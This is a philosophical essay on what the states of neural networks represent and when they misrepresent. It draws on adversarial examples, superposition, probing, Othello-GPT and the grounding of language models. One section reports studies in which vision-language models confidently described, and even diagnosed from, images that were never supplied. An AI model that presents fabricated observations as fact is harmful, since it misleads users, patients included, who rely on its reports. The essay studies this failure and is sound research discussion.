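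The disagreement matters most for Neander's theory, which holds that a sensory state represents the kind of thing it has the function of responding to. If the theory applies to these networks, the earlier finding suggests that the output "elephant" means something like "elephant-skin texture", and the later one suggests that it means "parts shaped like an elephant's". If content instead depends on what explained success in training, the output means "elephant" on both findings and is false of the cat. Getting the same answer from both findings doesn't make this second view more likely to be true, since scientists can discover that they were wrong about what a state represents.

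The newer networks better support the view that the content is the object. CLIP keeps at least three quarters of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues disrupt any one of these cues. Bergman argued that when many cues can produce a state, the best candidate for its content is what the cues have in common, which here is the object. A sceptic can still say that CLIP's outputs represent a list of cues, but would have to explain why these cues belong on one list, and the natural explanation is that elephants have all of them.

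### Patterns that people cannot see

Some cues are invisible to people. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a photograph of a panda that someone had altered too slightly for a person to notice. A network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Engineers call such images *adversarial examples*, and at first many thought they worked because networks had memorised noise in their training data.

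Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks respond to patterns that really do help to predict what a photograph shows. They define a feature f as any function that gives each image x a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when, for some positive ρ,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label. The duck counter's outline agrees with the duck label (both present or both absent) on 985 training images and disagrees on 15. Scoring each agreement as +1 and each disagreement as −1 gives an average of 0.97. A feature is *robust* if it remains useful even after the worst small change to each image. Standard training doesn't account for robustness, so a network will use a pattern invisible to people as readily as a tail or a pair of ears.

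To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing network put it in a different class, and changed its label to match. The altered images looked to a person like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

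| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. In that version, every altered bird might be labelled "cat", for example, so a network that had learned from what people can see would call ordinary birds cats. The new network got 43.7 per cent right, when guessing would give about 10 per cent, so it must have learned patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures of cats.

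This is like training a duck counter only on plastic decoys labelled "duck" and finding that it counts real ducks. The case is awkward for theories based on selected functions. On these theories, R got the content "duck" because ducks explained why responding to outlines earned good scores. In the new network's training, no picture labelled "cat" showed a cat, and the invisible pattern alone explained the network's success. By the same reasoning, its "cat" state means the pattern, even when it correctly classifies a cat. The new network might be said to have inherited the content "cat", since the pattern came from the first network, which had learned it from real cats. But this would stretch the idea of inheritance a long way, because the new network took over none of the first one's weights. The case is simple for a theory based on users' purposes, because the state means "cat" if people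 use the new network to sort photographs of animals.

The online journal Distill published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues. In one, Gabriel Goh found that faint traces of visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. In another, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) produced altered images that fooled one network but fooled a second network trained on the same task only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for images altered in the standard way. When he trained a new network on his images, it got only 2.5 per cent of ordinary pictures right, because it had learned the wrong labels attached to the images. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples depend on useful features.

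Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, then tested whether the invisible patterns are useful outside ordinary training with labels. They trained networks without labels, for example by having them fill in missing parts of images, and measured how accurate simple classifiers were when they used what these networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on visible, robust features reached at least 79 per cent of the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary images, whichever method was used. With invisible features, the lowest figure was 31 per cent, and on a harder set of images it was 13 per cent. The researchers concluded that the invisible patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

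Work since 2025 has looked for a cause in how networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap. This is called *superposition*. If features i and j correspond to directions f_i and f_j in the network's activity, then activating i with strength a_i also activates j a little, by

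a_i ⟨f_i, f_j⟩

where ⟨f_i, f_j⟩ measures the overlap. One such effect is usually too weak to matter, but many can add up. With invented numbers, 50 unrelated features, each active at 0.2 and overlapping the gibbon direction by 0.1, contribute 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, which might be as much as a real gibbon would.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. More superposition generally made these networks easier to fool, and training them to resist altered images reduced the superposition. They found indirect signs of the second effect in ResNet18, a real image classifier, but had no way to change its superposition directly, so they could not show that superposition makes real networks vulnerable. They suggest that superposition could also explain the 2019 result, because the altered images would contain mixtures of features that are useful in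 their own right. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects superposition with vulnerability to altered images.

The difference between a useful pattern and an accidental overlap matters for what the network's state represents. An image with a pattern that usually accompanies gibbons is like a plastic decoy, and Neander could say that the network is right about the pattern. If the "gibbon" state becomes active only because unrelated features overlap with it, the case is more like a short circuit, and Neander too could call it an error.

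Some adversarial examples seem to be decoys and others misfires. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates them by checking whether networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights also respond differently to the altered image than to the original. If they do, the alteration probably involves a feature of the data. If they don't, it exploits a flaw in one network. Many of the images that fooled a network after very slight alterations relied on such flaws, while those with larger alterations mostly relied on features. After random cropping, rotation and similar changes, images altered in the standard way kept their false classification 95 per cent of the time, but those designed to fool only one network returned to their original class in 86 per cent of cases. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two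 kinds, so there may be no general answer to whether adversarial examples are decoys or misfires.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

The networks in the earlier experiments always received some visual input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which accept both images and text, about images that had not been supplied. The questions covered 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest in late 2025. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing any doubt more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma, from scans and photographs that did not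 exist.

On six widely used tests of visual understanding, four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without any images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. On new questions, it beat all the larger models and scored over 10 per cent higher than radiologists on average.

These correct answers resemble the duck count that was right only because a real duck happened to be asleep behind a decoy. The X-ray may show what the model reports, but it had no part in producing the report, so Grice would deny that the model had seen it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also notes that measuring accuracy does not reveal this failure.

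A model that can answer questions without images may still use images when they are provided. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of questions right with images and 60 per cent without. It didn't need the images for that 60 per cent, but it may still have used them. One has to trace what actually produced the answer, as in the case where a duck and a decoy would each have set off R alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as a proxy, because one can't tell from the output alone which answers depended on the image. It then looks for a corresponding difference in the model's internal states.

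Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 did worse when told there was no image and asked to guess. They suggest that models reason differently when they proceed as if an image were there. A simpler possibility is that the instruction to guess made the model answer more cautiously, relying less on weak clues in the wording.

If an image is missing, the sentence "this X-ray shows a fracture" isn't about anything. But if someone uploads another patient's X-ray by mistake, the sentence is about that X-ray, and may be false even if the intended patient has a fracture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested both kinds of failure and trained a model to refuse in such cases. The model stopped describing blank images, but it still sometimes answered from a wrong image of the right kind, and it refused some questions about the correct image. It seems to be easier to detect a missing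 image than a wrong one.

The text-only model raises the same problem for theories based on selected functions as the labels in the duck counter's training. If the people or programs that wrote the questions had information about the X-rays, the patients' conditions influenced both the wording and the correct answers. One could then argue that the model's answers are about those conditions, even though it never received an X-ray. This argument fails where the clue is only a habit of the test writers, such as making one sort of option correct more often.

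The three main ways of fixing content give these verdicts on the experiments:

| Response | Content is the cue | Content is what explained success in training | Content is what users want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic's high estimate at a wall with no coin | True | False | False |
| "Elephant" for a cat with elephant skin | True | False | False |
| "Gibbon" for a panda with a pattern typical of gibbons | True | False | False |
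| "Gibbon" for a panda because of overlapping features | False | False | False |
| A correct answer about an X-ray nobody supplied | True of the question's wording | Depends on why the wording was a good clue | True of the intended X-ray, but by luck |

The first column applies only if the image or text contains a cue that the state can represent correctly. When nobody can see the pattern, the claim that such a cue is present needs an argument.

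### Real features or artefacts

Buckner accepts that the patterns in the 2019 experiment are useful, but denies that this makes them real features of what a photograph shows. Some useful patterns are *artefacts*, which come partly from the method of processing. For example, you can use a lens flare to work out where the light was in a scene, but there was no flare in the scene. Similarly, on one of Buckner's cycling routes in Germany, light flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine, with a jagged pattern in his vision. He had these migraines nowhere else at the time, so the pattern was a perfect sign of that forest, though not a feature of it.

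A pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Buckner connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. All the emeralds we have examined are grue as well as green, yet we expect future ones to be green. W. V. Quine's explanation was that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that was useful to our ancestors. If so, that sense may be a poor guide to which patterns matter in problems our ancestors never faced, such as predicting how proteins fold.

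Buckner proposes that researchers identify artefacts by tracing what produces a pattern, seeing whether it turns up under very different methods, or testing whether changing it changes anything else. Li and colleagues' experiment works as a test of the second kind, and the invisible patterns did badly on it. But a pattern can be real even if some methods can't use it, just as plumage can have real patterns that human eyes can't see. Buckner also warns that we need to know which differences between methods are relevant before we can interpret their agreement.

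If a pattern is an artefact, it is harder to maintain that the network correctly represents it. The duck's outline is on the lake, so R can be right or wrong about it. If a pattern exists only because of how a network processes images, there may be nothing in the scene for the network to be right about. But Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends on our purposes. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, which made them part of the intended picture. The theory that content is the cue therefore depends on users' interests more than its defenders might like.

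According to the blog post *The strangest error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a *strange error* as a misclassification so contrary to human judgement that we would question the sanity of a person who made it. They hope that a theory of artefacts might predict such errors. The post argues that this is doubtful, because predicting which patterns a network will pick up would require solving Goodman's puzzle. That may rule out a complete theory, but partial ones already exist. For example, Buckner mentions that engineers traced the checkerboard patterns produced by some image-generating networks to one processing step and found ways to reduce them.

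The strangeness of a mistake is also weak evidence about what the system represents. When a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon, the mistake looks strange because we can't see the pattern the network responded to. If we could, it might look as ordinary as mistaking a decoy for a duck.

### Looking like a thing and being one

People can anticipate some of the mistakes that networks make when classifying images. Buckner reports a 2019 study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people images that look meaningless but that networks classify with confidence, and asked them to choose the label a computer would give. People did much better than chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to us but have no way to distinguish looking like a thing from being that thing.

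This describes the duck counter well, but it doesn't settle whether R represents ducks or only their appearance. A person who says "it looks like a duck, but it's plastic" has separate thoughts about the appearance and the object. If a network can't separate them, nothing in its behaviour favours one reading over the other. The study also concerns images in which people can see some resemblance, so it doesn't explain the altered panda.

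### Contents that we lack

Both readings assume that we have a word for what the network represents. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI system might have *alien contents*, which no human language can express. They imagine a system that searches medical, weather, traffic and many other records to find out why people in a town are dying younger. It identifies a cause that connects some hospital patients, a flock of birds and a recent spell of high pressure but fits none of our categories. Similarly, a network's "cat" state might mean neither "cat" nor any pattern we could describe.

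Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with alien contents. We could find a content of our own that is similar to the alien one, or covers part of it, and use it to help us understand the alien one. Or we could adopt the alien content by introducing a word for whatever the system is classifying, much as a person can use a technical term while leaving its exact meaning to experts.

They claim only that alien contents are possible, and they treat image classifiers as a case where we want familiar ones. In their example, we want the output to mean that the picture shows a duck or a goose. If users' purposes fix content, that aim may determine what the output means. Otherwise, we would need a reason to prefer an alien content to a familiar one that is sometimes false. If we invented a word for whatever a network responds to, the disjunction problem would return. An alien content can avoid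 it only if something besides the network's responses determines what the word applies to.

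## How to tell an internal misfire from a broader content

Engineers can record and alter the activity of every unit in a network, which nobody can do with a frog's brain, but this doesn't by itself settle what the network represents. Suppose that a unit in an image network, like the symbol in Fodor's example, fires at horses and also at cows in the dark. The disjunction problem then returns, because the unit may mean "horse" and misfire at the cows, or mean something broader and be right about both.

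In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Steve and John note that researchers often look for a state inside a network that is active if and only if horses are involved. If the network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, its real horse state will fail that test. A researcher may then conclude that the state has several unrelated meanings, when it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong. The speakers consider asking what training optimised the state to do, although John doubts that this is the right solution.

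An apparent misfire can also come from the researcher's method rather than the network. One reader commented that if a method picks out a "cat" state that also responds to raccoons, the network may confuse the two animals, or the method may have picked out slightly the wrong state.

### What the state leads to

Another commenter on the dialogue proposes looking at predictions instead. Suppose the horse unit fires at a dark shape, and a torch then reveals a cow. If the system had given brown fur and black and white patches equal probability, the unit may mean "horse or cow at night". If it had confidently predicted a horse, it was wrong. The commenter prefers this test to asking about optimisation because we can mistake a comet for a star even though the difference never affected our ancestors' survival. That objection is stronger against evolutionary functions than against learned ones, since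 people learn to tell comets from stars.

The test works only on a system that makes predictions, such as a network that predicts the next frame of a video. We can compare that network's prediction with the frame that arrives. The duck counter only adds one to a total, so R gives us no further expectation to check.

A failed prediction also doesn't show which part of the system went wrong. The horse unit might correctly mean "horse or dark cow", and a later stage might wrongly classify the animal as a horse. Baker and colleagues describe a similar possibility in people whose prism glasses shift the visual scene, causing them to reach to one side of an object. Their visual systems still carry good information about where the object is, so the fault may lie in how they use it. Millikan would reply that if later stages always treat the unit's firing as a sign of a horse, and succeed only when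 there is one, then the unit means "horse".

A third commenter doubts that past selection can show that the unit misfires. If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. The response to this cow is a side effect of useful responses to earlier animals, just like the response to any new horse. The commenter suggests looking at future selection, for example whether the unit would stop responding to dark cows after a friend pointed out the horns. This is close to Buckner's theory. The objection is weaker if the training set included dark cows labelled "not a horse", because the unit then kept its role despite them, as R did despite the driftwood.

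### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers have two main ways to investigate a state like the horse unit. The first is *probing*, which has four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activity at one layer.
2. Label each input with the property of interest, such as whether it shows a horse.
3. Train a small separate classifier, the *probe*, to predict the label from the recorded activity alone.
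4. Test the probe on inputs that played no part in its training.

If the probe does well, the layer carries information about the property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the connection exact. Let Z be the label and h the recorded activity. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known. A probe's expected loss is never less than H(Z | h), so subtracting that loss from H(Z) gives a minimum for the information.

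Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, of which 500 show horses, 50 show cows in the dark and 450 show other things. The unit fires at every horse and every dark cow. H(Z) for the label "horse" is 1 bit, and the best probe's average loss is about 0.24 bits, so the unit carries about 0.76 bits of information about horses. If the researcher changes the label to "horse or dark cow", the loss falls to zero and the unit carries 0.99 bits. The probe does better with the broader label, but any label that includes the errors will have this advantage.

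The second method is *causal intervention*, in which the researcher changes a state while the network is running and sees how the output changes. Neuroscientists do something similar when they electrically stimulate the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Baker and colleagues report that stimulating it makes people see something face-like, while damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. Such evidence goes beyond probing because a brain or network may not use all the information a probe can extract.

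Baker and colleagues also use the face area to show that what counts as an error can depend on what task we assume the area has. They imagine that the area responds to face-like objects exactly as it does to faces. If a scientist assumes that its task is to identify other people, its response to an electric socket counts as a misrepresentation. But another scientist might describe the task differently, and Baker and colleagues say that measuring how usable the information is does not settle such disagreements.

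### Harding's three conditions

Harding combines the two methods in a framework for deciding whether a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property. It has three conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activity carries information about the property | Train a probe and see whether it succeeds on new inputs |
| Use | The system uses that information to do its task | Reduce the information and see whether performance falls |
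| Misrepresentation | The activity could be wrong about the property for a particular input | Intervene to see whether later layers treat the input as having a property it lacks |

Testing whether a model uses the information is hard because researchers don't know how later layers read it. Harding therefore considers every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. One might, for example, allow only linear probes that are no larger than necessary. An intervention *ablates* the information if it makes all of these probes less certain. It should also leave other information intact. Suppose a model correctly fills the gap in "The man with the children ... at us" with "waves". It may have used the fact that "man" is singular or its analysis of the sentence's structure, and an intervention that damaged both would not show which one it used.

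Ablation can't separate the two readings of the horse unit, because the unit passes the test for use on both. Suppose the network answers "horse" whenever the unit fires. Silencing the unit reduces the network's score on the 1,000 pictures from 950 to 500 if the task is to find horses, and from 1,000 to 450 if the task is to find horses or dark cows.

The third condition comes closer to the question. Broadly, Harding counts a state as incorrect if later layers, using it in the normal way, process the input as though it had a property it lacks. In Harding's toy example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it processed "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the state so that later layers treat "waltzes" as a noun should make the model classify the sentence as grammatical. The state's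 content would then depend on how the model uses it, and not just on which words trigger it.

This still requires a standard for the model's performance. Harding stipulates the task in advance, much as designers and users set it in an account based on deployment functions. Harding intends the framework to suit philosophers with different theories, and notes that they will disagree about errors caused by an uncooperative environment. Neander could accept all three conditions and still deny that a well-functioning horse unit makes an error when it responds to a dark cow.

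In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, none of which involves error. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. A map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto if its owner aligns it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. This seems right, but the horse unit might meet the four conditions both for "horse" and for "horse or dark cow". Yetman aims to show that language models use representations at all, and he leaves open what they represent.

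### A mistaken disc

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate probing with Othello-GPT, a network that learned from sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without any picture of the board. Experimenters can train a probe to predict from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares is empty or holds a black or a white disc. They work out the correct labels by following the moves, so the probe's training assumes that the board is the right thing to look for.

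If the probe reads a square wrongly, either the network has misrepresented the board or the probe has misread the network. We can use the rules of Othello to tell which. A player must place a disc so that it traps opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Suppose it is Black's turn and a row contains a black disc, a second disc and then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square if the second disc is white, but if that disc is black, the row does not make the move legal.

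Now suppose that the second disc is really black but the probe reads it as white, and no other line makes the move legal. There are two possible results:

- The network predicts a move to the empty square, and stops predicting it when the experimenter changes the state from "white" to "black". Later layers were treating the disc as white, so the state was probably wrong.
- The network already treats the move as illegal. The probe has probably misread the network.

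In a hypothetical case, a probe that is right about 98 per cent of squares makes 1,280 errors over 1,000 positions, and perhaps only 300 of them affect whether a move is legal. If the network's predictions agree with the probe in 210 of these cases and with the real board in 90, the test gives good evidence of 210 misrepresentations and 90 faults in the probe. It leaves the other 980 errors unexplained.

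The 210 cases come close to being errors by the network's own standard. One part of the network relies on the disc being white, and as a result the network predicts a move that could not occur in the games it learned to predict. The later layers treat the disc in exactly the way that works when it is white. This makes the state's success harder to explain if the state correctly means "white, or black in a confusing position" and the later layers are at fault. The experiment doesn't show whether the state is about a board or only about patterns in lists of moves, which is part of the wider question of whether text alone can connect a model with objects.

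### A name that seems familiar

A language model's invented answers raise the same question. Suppose a model has a feature, K, that usually fires on the names of people it has learned some facts about. When K is active, the model answers questions about the person. Otherwise, it says it doesn't know. Now suppose K fires on an unfamiliar name, and the model makes up a birthplace.

Imagine that a researcher tests K on 100 people about whom the model reliably answers questions correctly, and on 100 made-up names. K fires at 95 of the first group and 8 of the second. When she switches K off for those eight names, the model declines to answer. When she switches it on for the other 92, the model invents answers. She has shown that K controls whether the model answers, but K could still have any of these contents:

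| If K means | When K fires at the eight made-up names, it is |
|---|---|
| "The model has facts about this person" | False |
| "This name resembles names in the training text" | True, if they do resemble them |
| "Answer the question" | Neither true nor false |

The third possibility is that K is more like an instruction than a belief. Yetman distinguishes states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, from states that the world is supposed to fit, such as desires, and his conditions apply only to the first kind. The made-up birthplace is false whichever kind K is. But if K is more like an instruction, the model has followed it correctly, and the mistake lies in giving the instruction or in the answer itself.

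Researchers could test K with made-up names that sound ordinary and unusual names of people the model knows a lot about. If K responds to how ordinary a name sounds, Neander would have reason to prefer the second content. If K prevents a refusal and also triggers a lookup of stored facts in later layers, that counts against the third. If training rewarded correct answers and discouraged invented ones, K probably kept its role because the model usually had the facts.

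K differs from the horse unit because whether a model has learned facts about someone is a fact about the model. The researcher can therefore check it by asking the model further questions, without consulting the outside world. But if she called K a "known person" feature at the start and then described its eight unexpected firings as errors, she would be assuming the answer.

### When networks agree

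If two networks both treated dark cows as horses, that might seem to be evidence of a shared concept. Landau and Keren discuss a proposal of this sort, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that large models increasingly arrange their inputs in similar ways because they are all approximating the same reality. Researchers measure this similarity by checking whether inputs that one model treats as similar are also similar for another.

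Recent results suggest that networks agree less than they seemed to. Landau and Keren report that when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the greater number of chance matches in larger models, many of the similarities disappeared, though some more modest, local ones remained. Even a perfect match would not show whether the horse unit misfires or has a broader content, because networks can share a mistake as easily as a broad category.

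Baker and colleagues describe a more informative comparison, which feeds activity from one network into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, its later layers can use the first network's states. This is evidence about how the networks use those states, but both might use a state in the same way and misclassify the same cows.

### Egan's mathematical contents

Frances Egan has a deflationary answer, which Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* summarises and criticises. On her account, a part of a brain or machine computes a mathematical function, and its states represent only that function's inputs and outputs. Her standard example is the retina, which smooths out a pattern of light. Because neighbouring cells usually receive similar amounts of light, this makes sharp changes stand out, which helps an animal find edges. Egan thinks that when we say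 the retina represents edges, we are adding a convenient gloss about the world to the real explanation.

On this view, the horse unit turns an array of pixel values into a number. It does this as correctly for a dark cow as for a horse, so it makes no mathematical mistake. It misfires only relative to a gloss we chose because we are interested in horses. A unit with mathematical content can still go wrong in other ways. For example, Egan explains why someone's hand overshoots a cup by saying the motor system miscalculated a distance.

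Facchin replies that mathematical contents are no more definite than worldly ones. Take a device that uses two symbols, A and B, and outputs A only if both its inputs are A. If A means "true", the device computes "and". If A means "false", it computes "or". Connecting it to more such devices doesn't help, because we can always swap the two meanings throughout. Facchin also imagines an adding machine whose states we could read as standing for US presidents. Instead of adding 7 and 9 to get 16, it would then be combining Jackson and Harrison to get Lincoln. If a state must have definite content to misrepresent, Egan's account has the same problem as the theories she wanted to replace.

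Facchin's other objection concerns adversarial examples, such as the altered panda. An image that fools one network will often fool another in the same way, even if the two differ in weights, number of layers or training images. Facchin argues that the networks' internal mathematical contents can't explain the shared error, because those contents differ. The explanations researchers have proposed refer to features of objects or to what things look like. Engineers also knew what function these networks compute and were still surprised by the errors, which suggests to Facchin that knowing the function was not enough.

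This objection seems too strong. Two networks with different weights can compute nearly the same function from images to labels, just as two calculators can add by different methods, so they may share some mathematical content. Surprise doesn't show that the explanation was missing either, since people who know all the axioms of a theory can still be surprised by a theorem. Gorton and Lewis's later proposal, that many overlapping features add up to a false response, is also largely mathematical.

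Facchin has a stronger case about what we are trying to explain. A network that labels a panda "gibbon" may have computed its function perfectly. We have to mention pandas to say that it made a mistake. Egan can agree, and add that this is why the word "mistake" belongs to the gloss. Someone who accepts her account can still ask whether responding to a decoy is an error, but the answer will depend on why they are asking.

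### Do the parts stand for anything?

When we ask the question about the horse unit, we assume that a single unit has its own content. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) accepts that trained networks represent their subject matter, because their inputs and outputs stand for features of it. But he doubts that we have good reason to say the same of the units and layers in between.

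Duede compares two kinds of scientific model. In a simple regression equation, nearly every variable corresponds to something scientists have observed. A lattice gas model represents a fluid as points on a grid in discrete time steps. It reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but someone who took each part of the grid to correspond to a part of the fluid would draw false conclusions. Duede thinks we are justified in treating trained networks only as highly idealised models of this second kind.

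One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a material forms. Researchers observed that its first layer grouped chemical elements as the periodic table does, and that later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede objects that this assumes the layers represent elements and their interactions. Each layer transforms the one before it, so at most it might represent the previous layer, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting.

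If recognition is spread across the whole network, individual units may have no content to get wrong. A commenter on the dialogue imagines a unit that responds to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula". With enough such units, suitably arranged, a network could recognise horses perfectly, and it would be pointless to ask whether one of them had misfired at a cow. A unit could also respond to dark cows while later layers regularly corrected for it, so the network as a whole made no mistake.

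These are good reasons not to infer contents directly from correlations or from pictures of what excites a unit, but they are weaker against evidence from interventions. If changing one disc in Othello-GPT's internal state changed its predictions just as changing that disc on the board should, it would be hard to maintain that the state had no particular role. Duede could accept this, because he distinguishes a part's role in producing behaviour from its standing for some aspect of the subject, and he considers the second unproven.

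If his view is right, the image network still makes an error when it labels a dark cow "horse". The label is about the animal in the picture and is false, even if no unit inside the network has content that could be false.

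## Language models and objects known only through text

The duck counter at least had a camera pointed at the lake. A language model that learns only from text never encounters ducks, decoys or anything else except through words, so it is harder to see how it could be wrong about them. The model receives text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a training text, it gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is

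−ln p

where p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then lowers this loss.

Suppose a user asks a model when the delegates signed the US Declaration of Independence, and it answers "4 July 1776". This is a common mistake. Congress approved the text on that day, but most delegates signed it on 2 August. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of the training texts that date the signing give 4 July and 30 per cent give 2 August. If each date is a single token, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gave 2 August a probability of 0.9 and 4 July a probability of 0.1 would have an average loss of about 1.64. The model that predicts the training texts better is therefore more likely to give the wrong date.

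When the model answers a user, there is no original text to compare with its answer, so the answer is neither a good nor a bad prediction. The answer is still a false English sentence, but that doesn't by itself show that the model is mistaken, just as a misprint that makes the sentence on a plaque false doesn't show that the plaque is mistaken. To show that the model has misrepresented something, we would have to find a state inside it with false content.

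The final probabilities are a poor candidate for a false state. Chatbots often choose tokens partly at random, so the same probabilities could have led to the answer "2 August". Neither answer would make them false, just as neither rain nor dry weather makes a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain false. A better candidate would be an earlier state that several answers depend on. Suppose the model answers "4 July" and also says that the delegates signed two days after Congress voted for independence on 2 July. If a researcher changes one internal state, D, the model gives the date as 2 August and the interval as 31 days. The model uses D as a stored date for the signing, but D could represent when the signing happened, which would make it false, or the date people usually write, which would make it true.

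### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more entries. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the same question arises for the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models compute with. They revised their argument considerably before publishing it in 2026.

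Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the problem with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer them both. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways might never notice. But the octopus knows nothing about coconuts or trees, so when it sends the word "coconut", the word seems to have meaning only for the castaways.

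Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The same system's representations of how dogs look, sound or feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the speakers in a conversation agree that they mean |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, for example in a database |

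They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds connect representations with other representations, and don't explain how any of them connects with the world. An internal picture of a dog, for instance, also needs something to make it a picture of dogs. (Words like "and" may be an exception, because their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.) D needs referential grounding to be wrong about the signing and not just about words.

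*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. One answer is that it makes misrepresentation possible. Cells in the visual cortex don't understand edges, but they can signal an edge where there is none, as they do when people see the outline of a triangle that nobody drew.

### The link through human writers

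On the published account, a state has referential grounding if it meets two conditions:

1. It stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world.
2. A history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is the easier one for a language model to meet. People write about things they have seen, done or heard about, so what happens in the world affects what they write. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model with someone who has never been near enriched uranium but can still think and talk about it, because other people have passed on what they know. In a later blog post about their paper, they accept that a model is substantially different from a living thing because it depends completely on other people.

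They call the resulting meaning "intrinsic" because it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the model. This is weaker than original content, since the people who wrote the text already had thoughts about uranium, but it is enough for error. A pupil who learns a false date from a book is wrong about the event, even though other people's thoughts and words made it possible for her to think about it.

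The writers who give the wrong date do so because something important did happen on 4 July, so D is causally connected to the events of that summer. But the same causal chain connects D to the approval of the text, the signing, and the writers' confusion of the two. Which of these D is about has to depend on the second condition.

### Functions beyond prediction

Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token a language model's *proximate function*. They say a model can also have an *ultimate function*, such as describing the world accurately, which it achieves by predicting tokens. Their main argument for this concerns the training that follows the first stage, *pre-training*. Engineers usually tune a chatbot after pre-training, using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict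 those judgements and then adjusts the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers highly.

In a simplified example, the judges prefer whichever answer contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. The tuning then strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, and the model's success depends on how the world is. States kept for this reason have the function of carrying information about the world. The model may still "hallucinate", or make things up, because a state can have this function even if it often fails to perform it. If D belongs to such a system, D is false about the signing.

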